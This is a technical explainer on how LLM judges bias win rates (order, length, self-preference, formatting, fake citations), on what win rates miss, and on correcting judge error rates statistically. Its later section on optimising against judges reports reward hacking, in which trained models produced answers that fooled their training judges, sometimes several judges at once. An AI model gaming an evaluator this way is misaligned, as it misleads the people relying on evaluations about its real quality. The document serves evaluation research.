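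Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, measure position bias against human choices, using HH-RLHF among other data. They take the judge's accuracy when the human-preferred answer comes first and subtract its accuracy when that answer comes second. They also correct for random flips. If a judge flips its verdict with probability q, then

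true accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

Random flips in a judge's verdicts can hide part of its bias toward one order of the responses. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time with the two responses in one order and 60% in the other, an apparent bias of 20 points. If it flips 10% of its verdicts at random, its accuracies without those flips would be 87.5% and 62.5%, a bias of 25 points.

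### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

Longer answers have also tended to win, whatever their content. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. A developer could therefore raise this model's win rate from 50% to 64.3% by adding one sentence to the prompt.

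Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

As in the formula for reward models, σ turns the sum into a probability. The model term captures how much better the tested model is than the baseline in general, and the instruction term captures how that lead varies with the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient φ measures how the judge responds to length for this pair of models. Because tanh levels off, going from long to very long adds little. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability with the length term set to zero and the other two terms unchanged.

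For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the predicted chance of winning is 69%. Without the length term it is 55%, so most of the apparent lead comes from length.

With the correction for length, the baseline model's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The win rate of an older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

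The method is harder to apply to a single paper's 300 prompts. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction from more than 120 models on their leaderboard. A researcher comparing two methods on new prompts would have to leave out the difficulty term, which makes the estimate less precise.

The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues manipulated a set of GPT-4 answers so that the correction raised their win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. More generally, answers with no real content have achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

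### When length carries content

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split the win rate into two parts. "Desirability" doesn't depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, while "information mass" is the amount of information in the answer. In their experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass.

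If a method's answers are longer because they include a necessary step or warning, setting the length term to zero removes credit the method deserves. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, acknowledges the same weakness in its own adjustment for style, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Length and content change together in observed answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect of length is bias.

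Experiments can separate the effect of length from that of quality. Soumik took 50 answers and had a model expand each to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

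A judge that always preferred longer answers would easily pass the second test. Claude and GPT-4o are the informative cases because they chose the longer answer when it contained more, but didn't favour it when it was only wordier.

### Some judges now penalise padding

CALM's length test adds redundant sentences to the worse of two answers, so it can detect only a judge that rewards padding. Because a judge that penalizes padding passes easily, Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer.

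When the padding was on the worse answer, the excess was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 3 for the 2026 judges. When the padding was on the better answer, the excess for the 2026 judges was 10 to 19 points. They stopped preferring some good answers once padding made them wordy, even though they were instructed to ignore length.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the padded sentences repeat what the answer already contains and many people would also prefer the shorter version. But a method that produces wordy answers may now lose comparisons it would have won in 2023, so it would be unwise to apply the old correction without checking its direction.

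Not all recent judges have changed in this way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The researchers who voted had no clear preference about length, while Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge, had almost no length preference. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

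These results are compatible with the padding test. The longer scientific answers probably contained extra material, even after a statistical control for unique content, whereas the padding was deliberately redundant.

### When the reward model and the judge share a bias

A model judge helps detect reward hacking only if its errors differ from the reward model's. Both learn from human preferences, and people often choose the longer answer, so both can acquire a bias toward length.

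Suppose a steering method makes answers longer but no better. The reward model scores the new answers half a point higher because of their length, which corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that a person would prefer them. The judge picks the longer answer in 60% of comparisons. The two results look like strong evidence of improvement because they nearly match, but both reflect only the added length.

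Steering makes this worse because it favors whatever text raises the reward. If the reward model has an error that the judge doesn't share, the win rate will eventually fall under heavy steering, as it did for ARGS. If the judge does share the error, the reward and the win rate both rise. The ARGS judge prompt adds to this risk by making detail a criterion.

Two reward models can also differ in the direction of their bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer correct answers over incorrect ones on school maths problems. A model based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four others, from the Skywork and AllenAI families, were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Whether a reward model and a judge make the same errors therefore depends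 on the pair. Papers could at least report average answer length beside the win rate, so that readers can see when the two rise together.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. To test for it, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarise 2,000 news articles, then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. They averaged the judge's confidence over both orders of the summaries to cancel position bias.

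One study found self-preference without using human ratings. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% preference over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% preference over GPT-4's, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one judge must favour its own summaries too much. Every pair of models in the study showed this pattern.

The judges could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, self-preference increased roughly in line with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths, showed the same relationship.

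In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as their own. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. This is evidence that authorship labels can affect a verdict, but ordinary win-rate tests don't include them.

A simpler explanation is that judges favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that was predictable to them. A model's own answers are predictable to it because it generated them. If this explanation is right, a judge will also favour text in a similar style from other sources, such as models trained on its output. GPT-4 wrote neither answer in the ARGS comparisons, but it could still have favoured the one more like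 its own writing.

### Telling self-preference from merit

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. If they are better than a weak model's answers every time, an unbiased judge should choose them every time too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about studies that only count how often a judge picks its own answers. It also reports that several advanced models are good at telling answers apart but still show pronounced self-preference.

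Asking several judges to score the same answers holds quality fixed. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers an average of 6.98, while other judges gave them 6.38. But a judge that scores every model's answers generously would produce the same gap. The *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* results in the table show why this general generosity matters. Each row gives one judge's win rates for four models against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

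| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. Most of that gap seems to come from Mistral Large favouring the baseline less decisively, not from self-preference, because it also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo 9.6 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large ranked itself below Claude 3 Opus, and all three judges put the models in the same order.

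*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controlled for quality and severity on a creative task. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the advantage largely disappeared after these controls. Separately, a judge scored the same work higher under a "self" label and lower under an "other" label.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter design. They started with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. Choosing that answer is an error, but it might be an honest one, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Self-preference is the difference

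P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

Across repeats of four earlier studies, uncertainty about the answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading test, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of being right, and gave other models' wrong answers a chance 6.5 points higher. Without that comparison, the 30.0% could look like bias toward its own answers.

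Some bias remained. On AlpacaEval prompts, Gemma-2-9B favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points more than other models' worse answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining bias was about zero for the three smallest models and 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These prompts have no checkable answers, so a panel of three other models judged which answer was worse, and the panel's preferences may have affected the results. Most of the judges were models from 2024, so the study doesn't establish how biased the judges of late 2026 are. Using a judge unrelated to either method is still a simple precaution.

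### Formatting, tone and fake citations

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The bias toward markdown was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Researchers can avoid this bias by removing the formatting from both answers before judging, unless the method is meant to improve formatting.

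CALM also tests whether emotional tone or signs of authority change a judge's verdict. A language model rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or adds an invented source. Other tests add a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, or name a famous model as its author. The table gives the excess in points for Lukassen and colleagues' judges.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
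|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

The newer judges largely ignore claims about popularity and authorship, but they react to tone and citations at least as strongly as GPT-4o does. Ye and colleagues found judges that openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. In the 2026 figures, a fake citation usually distorts verdicts more when it is on the better answer than on the worse one, which suggests that the reaction has often reversed.

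As with padding, some of these changes in verdict may be justified. An invented source is a fault, and an angry explanation of a maths problem is probably less clear than a calm one. The tests show that these features affect verdicts, but we would need human judgements of the same edited answers to know how much of the effect is unwarranted.

### How well do the remedies work?

Soumik also compared several remedies, three of which are shown in the table. The "combined" design asks the judge for step-by-step reasoning and separate scores for five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Both designs that use two orders count contradictory verdicts as ties. The MT-Bench figures show agreement with people, including ties. LLMBar contains deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

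| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
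| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

On MT-Bench, three improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many combinations: the combined design with Claude, the combined design with Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning alone with Claude, which raised agreement to 65.2%. Reasoning alone also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar to 87.0%.

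Judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and Soumik advises against it for such data. Much of that loss probably comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so when the two verdicts disagree, the resulting tie counts as wrong. One of those verdicts is right, however, so judging the pair once in random order would give the right answer half the time. Giving half a point for each tie would therefore remove most of the loss. A win rate that counts ties as half already does this, so the LLMBar result is a weak reason to stop judging both orders.

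None of the remedies reduced length bias in every judge. Reasoning lowered the bias toward markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both remained far from neutral.

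## What would a win rate miss even if the judge were perfect?

Even if a judge had no biases and its verdict on every pair matched what people prefer, its win rates would still count a narrow win the same as a huge one, would not measure variety and would depend on the choice of baseline. There is nevertheless a serious argument that win rates are the right measure, and its assumptions explain these gaps.

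### The case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that a form of win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model when the only evidence is people's choices between pairs of answers. They derive this from two conditions.

One condition covers the simplest case, where there is a single prompt and the model and the baseline each have one fixed answer. The score must then depend only on the probability that people prefer the model's answer to the baseline's, and it must rise with that probability. Otherwise a model could score well by giving an answer that people like less.

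The other condition covers mixtures. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B the other 70%, its score must be 30% of A's score plus 70% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of baseline answers. Each answer therefore counts in proportion to how often the model gives it.

The proof combines the two. Any model is a mixture of models that always give one answer, so the mixture rule breaks its score down into the scores of those simpler models. Doing the same for the prompts and the baseline leaves only simple cases, whose scores the condition on preferences already fixes. The result is

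score = average of h(P(the model's answer is preferred to the baseline's))

The average is over prompts, the model's answers and the baseline's answers. h can be any increasing function, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The mixture rule excludes some measures that look reasonable, such as DPO's training objective, which rewards a model for ranking stored pairs of answers correctly. Zhang and Ranganath describe a model that correctly ranks a good answer above a slightly worse one but usually writes a third answer that is terrible. This model does well on DPO's objective but would have a very low win rate, and the win rate is more useful to people who read its answers.

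The theorem doesn't determine h, though, and the choice of h can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while model B has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 15% chance on the rest. A has the higher win rate, 60% to 57%. But if h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), B scores higher, 1.43 to 0.41. With that h, if people's choices follow the formula used to train reward models, the score equals the model's average reward minus the baseline's, so average reward is also a form of win rate.

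The theorem also assumes that every comparison has a winner, so it doesn't justify the win–tie rate.

### Slight wins and disasters

A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each response is. If a method beats the baseline 8 to 7 in 60 comparisons and loses 2 to 7 in another 40, on the judge's ten-point scale, its win rate is 60% but its average score is 1.4 points below the baseline's.

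Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method can always find the better model from wins and losses alone. For example, suppose two models differ on only two prompts, with model A giving the better medical advice and model B writing the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the advice and the other about the poem. Their records of wins and losses are identical, so any procedure based on those records picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

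No choice of h solves this, because h only transforms the probability that people prefer an answer. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The two probabilities are almost the same, even though the medical advice could do far more harm.

A win rate counts every win equally, no matter how much better the winning answer is. Whitfill and Slocum measured this difference by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. One pair had a value of 6.34 because the worse "answer" was only a spreadsheet error message. Another had a value of 0.13 because both answers were accurate and one was a little more formal and informative.

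They then trained one model on wins and losses and another on the amounts. On new pairs, the two models produced the preferred answer at almost the same rate, 51.1% and 51.6%. Weighting each pair by its value raised the rates to 52.8% and 56.7%. The model trained on amounts did better on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style.

Ignoring the stakes often does no harm. In a smaller test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on three prompts and said which model they preferred overall. Training on wins and losses favoured the annotator's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, compared with 90% for training on the amounts. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Ignoring the stakes does the most harm when failures are rare but serious, as with harmful requests. The amounts are also only rough, because nobody had to pay them.

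Averaging the judge's scores would keep some of the information about margins that the ARGS procedure discards. But a ten-point scale limits how far apart a dull answer and a dangerous one can score, and a four-point gap needn't matter twice as much as a two-point gap.

### Why variety earns nothing

For a fixed baseline and a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) the chance that y beats the baseline's answer. The expected win rate is

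win rate = Σ π(y) × q(y)

A win rate would miss the diversity of a model's answers. Suppose two quite different answers each win 70% of the time. A model that always gives one of them has a win rate of 70%, and so does a model that gives each half the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 70%), even if users would value having both.

If the second answer wins 69% of the time instead, the varied model drops to 69.5% and falls behind the model that always repeats itself. The formula is a weighted average, which can't exceed its largest value. Always giving the single best answer is therefore optimal, and variety can at best leave the win rate unchanged.

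The same holds for any objective that averages a score over single answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about maximising reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for training in which a program checks answers for correctness. Once a model gives only correct answers, the objective has the same value however the model divides its probability among them. Whether the model keeps several solutions or only one then depends on incidental details of training.

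Zhang and Ranganath's theorem can't be used to argue that diversity doesn't matter, because its mixture rule excludes every measure of between-answer diversity. A model that always gives answer A has zero between-answer diversity, and so does one that always gives answer B. The rule would therefore require a model that alternates between A and B to score zero too, even though its answers differ.

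The exp(r/β) formula keeps an aligned model close to the original and so preserves some variety, but the win rate doesn't measure that variety.

A score rewards variety only if it considers several answers together and allows for different tastes. Suppose 55% of users like only answer A, 45% like only answer B, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. If each user sees one answer, always giving A is best and pleases 55%. If each user sees two, always giving A still pleases 55%, but a model that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time pleases about 75%.

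GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a training objective. They sample several answers from the model, along with several reward functions that each represent a different view of what is good. They take the best answer's score under each reward function and average these scores. They prove that if several reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single answer, the model that maximizes this objective gives all of those answers equally often.

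The objective needs both several reward functions and credit for the best of several attempts. With only one reward function, a model that repeats its best answer is still optimal, even if the objective counts the best of several attempts. The same is true if there are several reward functions but the objective scores one answer at a time, because the rewards average out to a single function. This also requires someone to specify the range of tastes, which ordinary comparisons of two answers don't provide.

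### How A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A

A win rate is measured against a particular baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose three people each have a consistent ranking of three models.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose Ana and Cleo prefer model A to model B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each model beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

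Against baseline C, B has a win rate of 67% and A has 33%, so B looks much better. But in a direct comparison, A beats B 67% of the time.

A cycle can also arise without disagreement between people. With three prompts in place of the three people, one perfectly consistent person could produce the same table, because A may be best at poems, B at recipes and C at code. Win rates allow cycles because they discard the margins. Average scores are numbers on a scale, so they can't form one.

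### Cycles in a judge's verdicts

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval. For groups of three models, they had a judge compare every pair in both orders and counted the instructions on which the verdicts formed a cycle.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among the three models' answers formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the models differed widely in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23%, whatever the gaps between the models. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably produced most of its cycles because it couldn't tell the answers apart. Position bias affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

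GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias isn't the whole explanation.

Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycles in the average results, meaning no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as long as the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. They did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level in direct comparison, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should have won about as often against Claude, but it won 72%.

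These differences changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% kept their rank from one list to another. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since many of the models have similar scores. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, for example, GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4 Turbo by one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

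The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other and a Bradley–Terry model ranks them. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The gain is small, and ranking 20 models this way takes 190 pairings instead of the 19 needed with a single baseline. A version with fewer pairings, which matches each new model mainly against opponents of similar strength, performed almost as well.

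A tournament makes the ranking depend less on any one opponent, but it doesn't remove a real cycle. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, Bradley–Terry would give all three models the same strength. That is a fair summary, but it hides that each model clearly beats one of the others.

### Is the judge wrong, or are the preferences cyclic?

Even a perfect judge would reproduce a cycle that comes from what people want, because a better judge would remove only the cycles that come from the judge's errors.

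Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random error could explain the cycles. Seven open models repeatedly chose between pairs from sets of 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of each pair. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. They calculated how much inconsistency a single ranking with random noise could produce. The models were more inconsistent than that in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed.

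Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, as the combined votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo do. Such a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about four rankings, and two or three best described human choices.

A mixture of rankings can reflect errors as well as legitimate differences of opinion. One model, OLMo 3 7B, behaved as if it had nearly five rankings of American cities by population. There is only one correct order, so the cycles in its preferences must be errors. On jokes, the same pattern could reflect real differences in taste. To find out, a researcher would need enough human choices on the same items to see whether people's majority preferences also form a cycle. Xu and colleagues had no human verdicts on their pairs of answers.

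### Strong and weak baselines

Even without cycles, some baselines are better than others for telling models apart. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models as the baseline on 750 prompts, with five judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others.

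The choice of baseline had as large an effect as the choice of judge. Going from the best judge to the worst lowered the correlation with human rankings by 0.18, while going from the best baseline to the worst lowered it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

CARDS's 99% win–tie rate against an unsteered LLaMA-7B has the same weakness. A much better method could score at most one point higher, so this baseline can't separate good methods from excellent ones.

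Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a single baseline only when there is a natural one, such as the existing method that a new one modifies, or when a full leaderboard makes it unavoidable. For a leaderboard, they suggest using a model of medium strength as the baseline. With three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

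Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS directly with each of the other decoding methods, so their figures don't depend on an intermediate opponent. But the figures don't rank the other methods against one another. Although ARGS had a higher win–tie rate against contrastive search than against nucleus sampling, this doesn't establish that nucleus sampling would beat contrastive search.

### When the measure becomes the target

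These gaps matter more once someone optimises the win rate. Training a model only to win would make one answer dangerous if that made two others slightly better, and would push the model towards a single best answer to each prompt. A researcher who tries many steering strengths and publishes the one with the highest win rate is also optimising, though less strongly. If the judge is imperfect, optimisation can also exploit its errors.

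For example, in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to solve math problems in different ways, not just to word the same solution differently. A judge grouped each problem's correct solutions by approach. In training, each correct solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, so rarer approaches received larger bonuses. Two variants used slightly different formulas.

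The training judge was a Qwen model. Lee and colleagues also scored the results with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. GPT-5.2 had agreed with human labels on 85% of a set of solution pairs. The table shows the average number of different approaches each judge found in 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Qwen (used in training) | GPT-5.2 (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
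| With bonus, 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With bonus, smoothed 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With bonus, 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

By Qwen's count, two of the three bonuses left the model with slightly more approaches than training on correctness alone, but by GPT-5.2's count, all three left it with clearly fewer. Both judges counted fewer approaches than before training, so the bonuses didn't raise even the measure they rewarded above its starting point. With the 1/√n bonus, Qwen's count fell by only 18%, while GPT-5.2's fell by 38%. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that Qwen was much more likely than GPT-5.2 to count as different.

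The experiment used one small model, and people didn't check the solutions written after training. Still, the result fits another in the same paper, where training rewarded differences in wording. The wording became more varied between the 25th and 100th training steps, but about 81% of that increase came from solutions that used the same approach.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that its score will remain accurate under optimisation.

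A second judge is a useful check, but both judges can be wrong in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models against small judges and scored them with a larger one. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from them rose while those from the larger judge fell, which exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned first, both sets of scores rose because the trained models had found answers that misled both judges. One of these trained models, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to a third judge, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

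## How can win rates from a biased judge be corrected and reported?

Researchers can correct a judge's win rate if people also judge some of the comparisons. These human labels show how often the judge is wrong and which method its mistakes favour. The corrected win rate is usually less precise than the original appeared, and labels from poorly chosen comparisons can make it less accurate than the uncorrected one.

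### Correcting for two error rates

Leaving ties aside for now, we call a comparison a true win if people prefer the tested method's answer, and a true loss if they prefer the baseline's. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of true wins that it labels as wins. Its specificity, q0, is the share of true losses that it labels as losses.

If θ is the true win rate, the judge correctly reports a win in θ × q1 of all comparisons. It also mistakes some losses for wins, which adds (1 − θ) × (1 − q0). The observed win rate is therefore

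observed = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. In the paper's main example, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7, so the judge misses 10% of true wins and counts 30% of true losses as wins.

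| True win rate | Win rate under this judge |
|---|---|
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

When two methods are equally good, the one the judge favours gets a 60% win rate. A favoured method that people prefer only a third of the time gets 50%, so it looks as good as its baseline. When the true win rate is above 75%, the judge understates it, because the wins it misses outnumber the losses it counts as wins.

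The correction can greatly change a figure like the 64.33% that ARGS scored against greedy decoding. If "won or tied" counts as one outcome and "lost" as the other, the corrected rate is 70% when q1 and q0 are both 0.85, 57% when q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7, and 44% when q1 is 0.95 and q0 is 0.6. Each of these judges would agree with people on 75% to 85% of the comparisons, so human verdicts on the ARGS answers are needed to determine which correction is right.

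### Ties add more error rates

Allowing ties increases the kinds of mistake a judge can make from two to six. The table shows a hypothetical judge that tends to favor the tested method when people see no difference.

| People's verdict | Judge says win | Judge says tie | Judge says loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Tie | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Loss | 10% | 15% | 75% |

If people's verdicts are 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, this judge's verdicts will be 43%, 20% and 37%. Lee and colleagues show how to recover the human rates from the judge's by treating the table as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each verdict. The method needs enough labelled examples of every outcome, which are hard to get if people rarely declare ties.

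Merging wins and ties to get back to two outcomes, as in the ARGS calculation above, makes the judge's sensitivity depend on the ratio of true wins to true ties. The invented judge calls a win or tie on 95% of true wins but only 75% of true ties. Its sensitivity for the merged outcome is 88% if true wins outnumber true ties by two to one, and 82% if the proportions are reversed. An error rate measured on one pair of methods would therefore be wrong for another pair with more ties, even if the judge treated each kind of comparison the same way.

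Lee and colleagues tested the larger correction in a simulation with six review scores, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The simulated judge gave "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 papers, when the correct number was 250. Correcting with 200 labelled papers brought the estimate down to 265 but made its standard error about five times as large.

### Human labels alone can be more precise

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected win rate. Its variance is approximately

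[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the observed win rate over n comparisons, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of true wins and true losses in the labelled set. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

With 300 comparisons, an observed win rate of 60%, and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected win rate for the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 is 50%, give or take 12.9 points. The uncorrected 60% would have a margin of only 5.5 points, despite being 10 points too high. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the corrected margin only to 8.9 points. Estimating the win rate from the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, so in this case the researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

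Lee and colleagues calculate that if q1 and q0 are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. When both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise if the true win rate is between 17% and 83%. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench is at the threshold, and its 70% agreement on the closest pairs of models is far below it.

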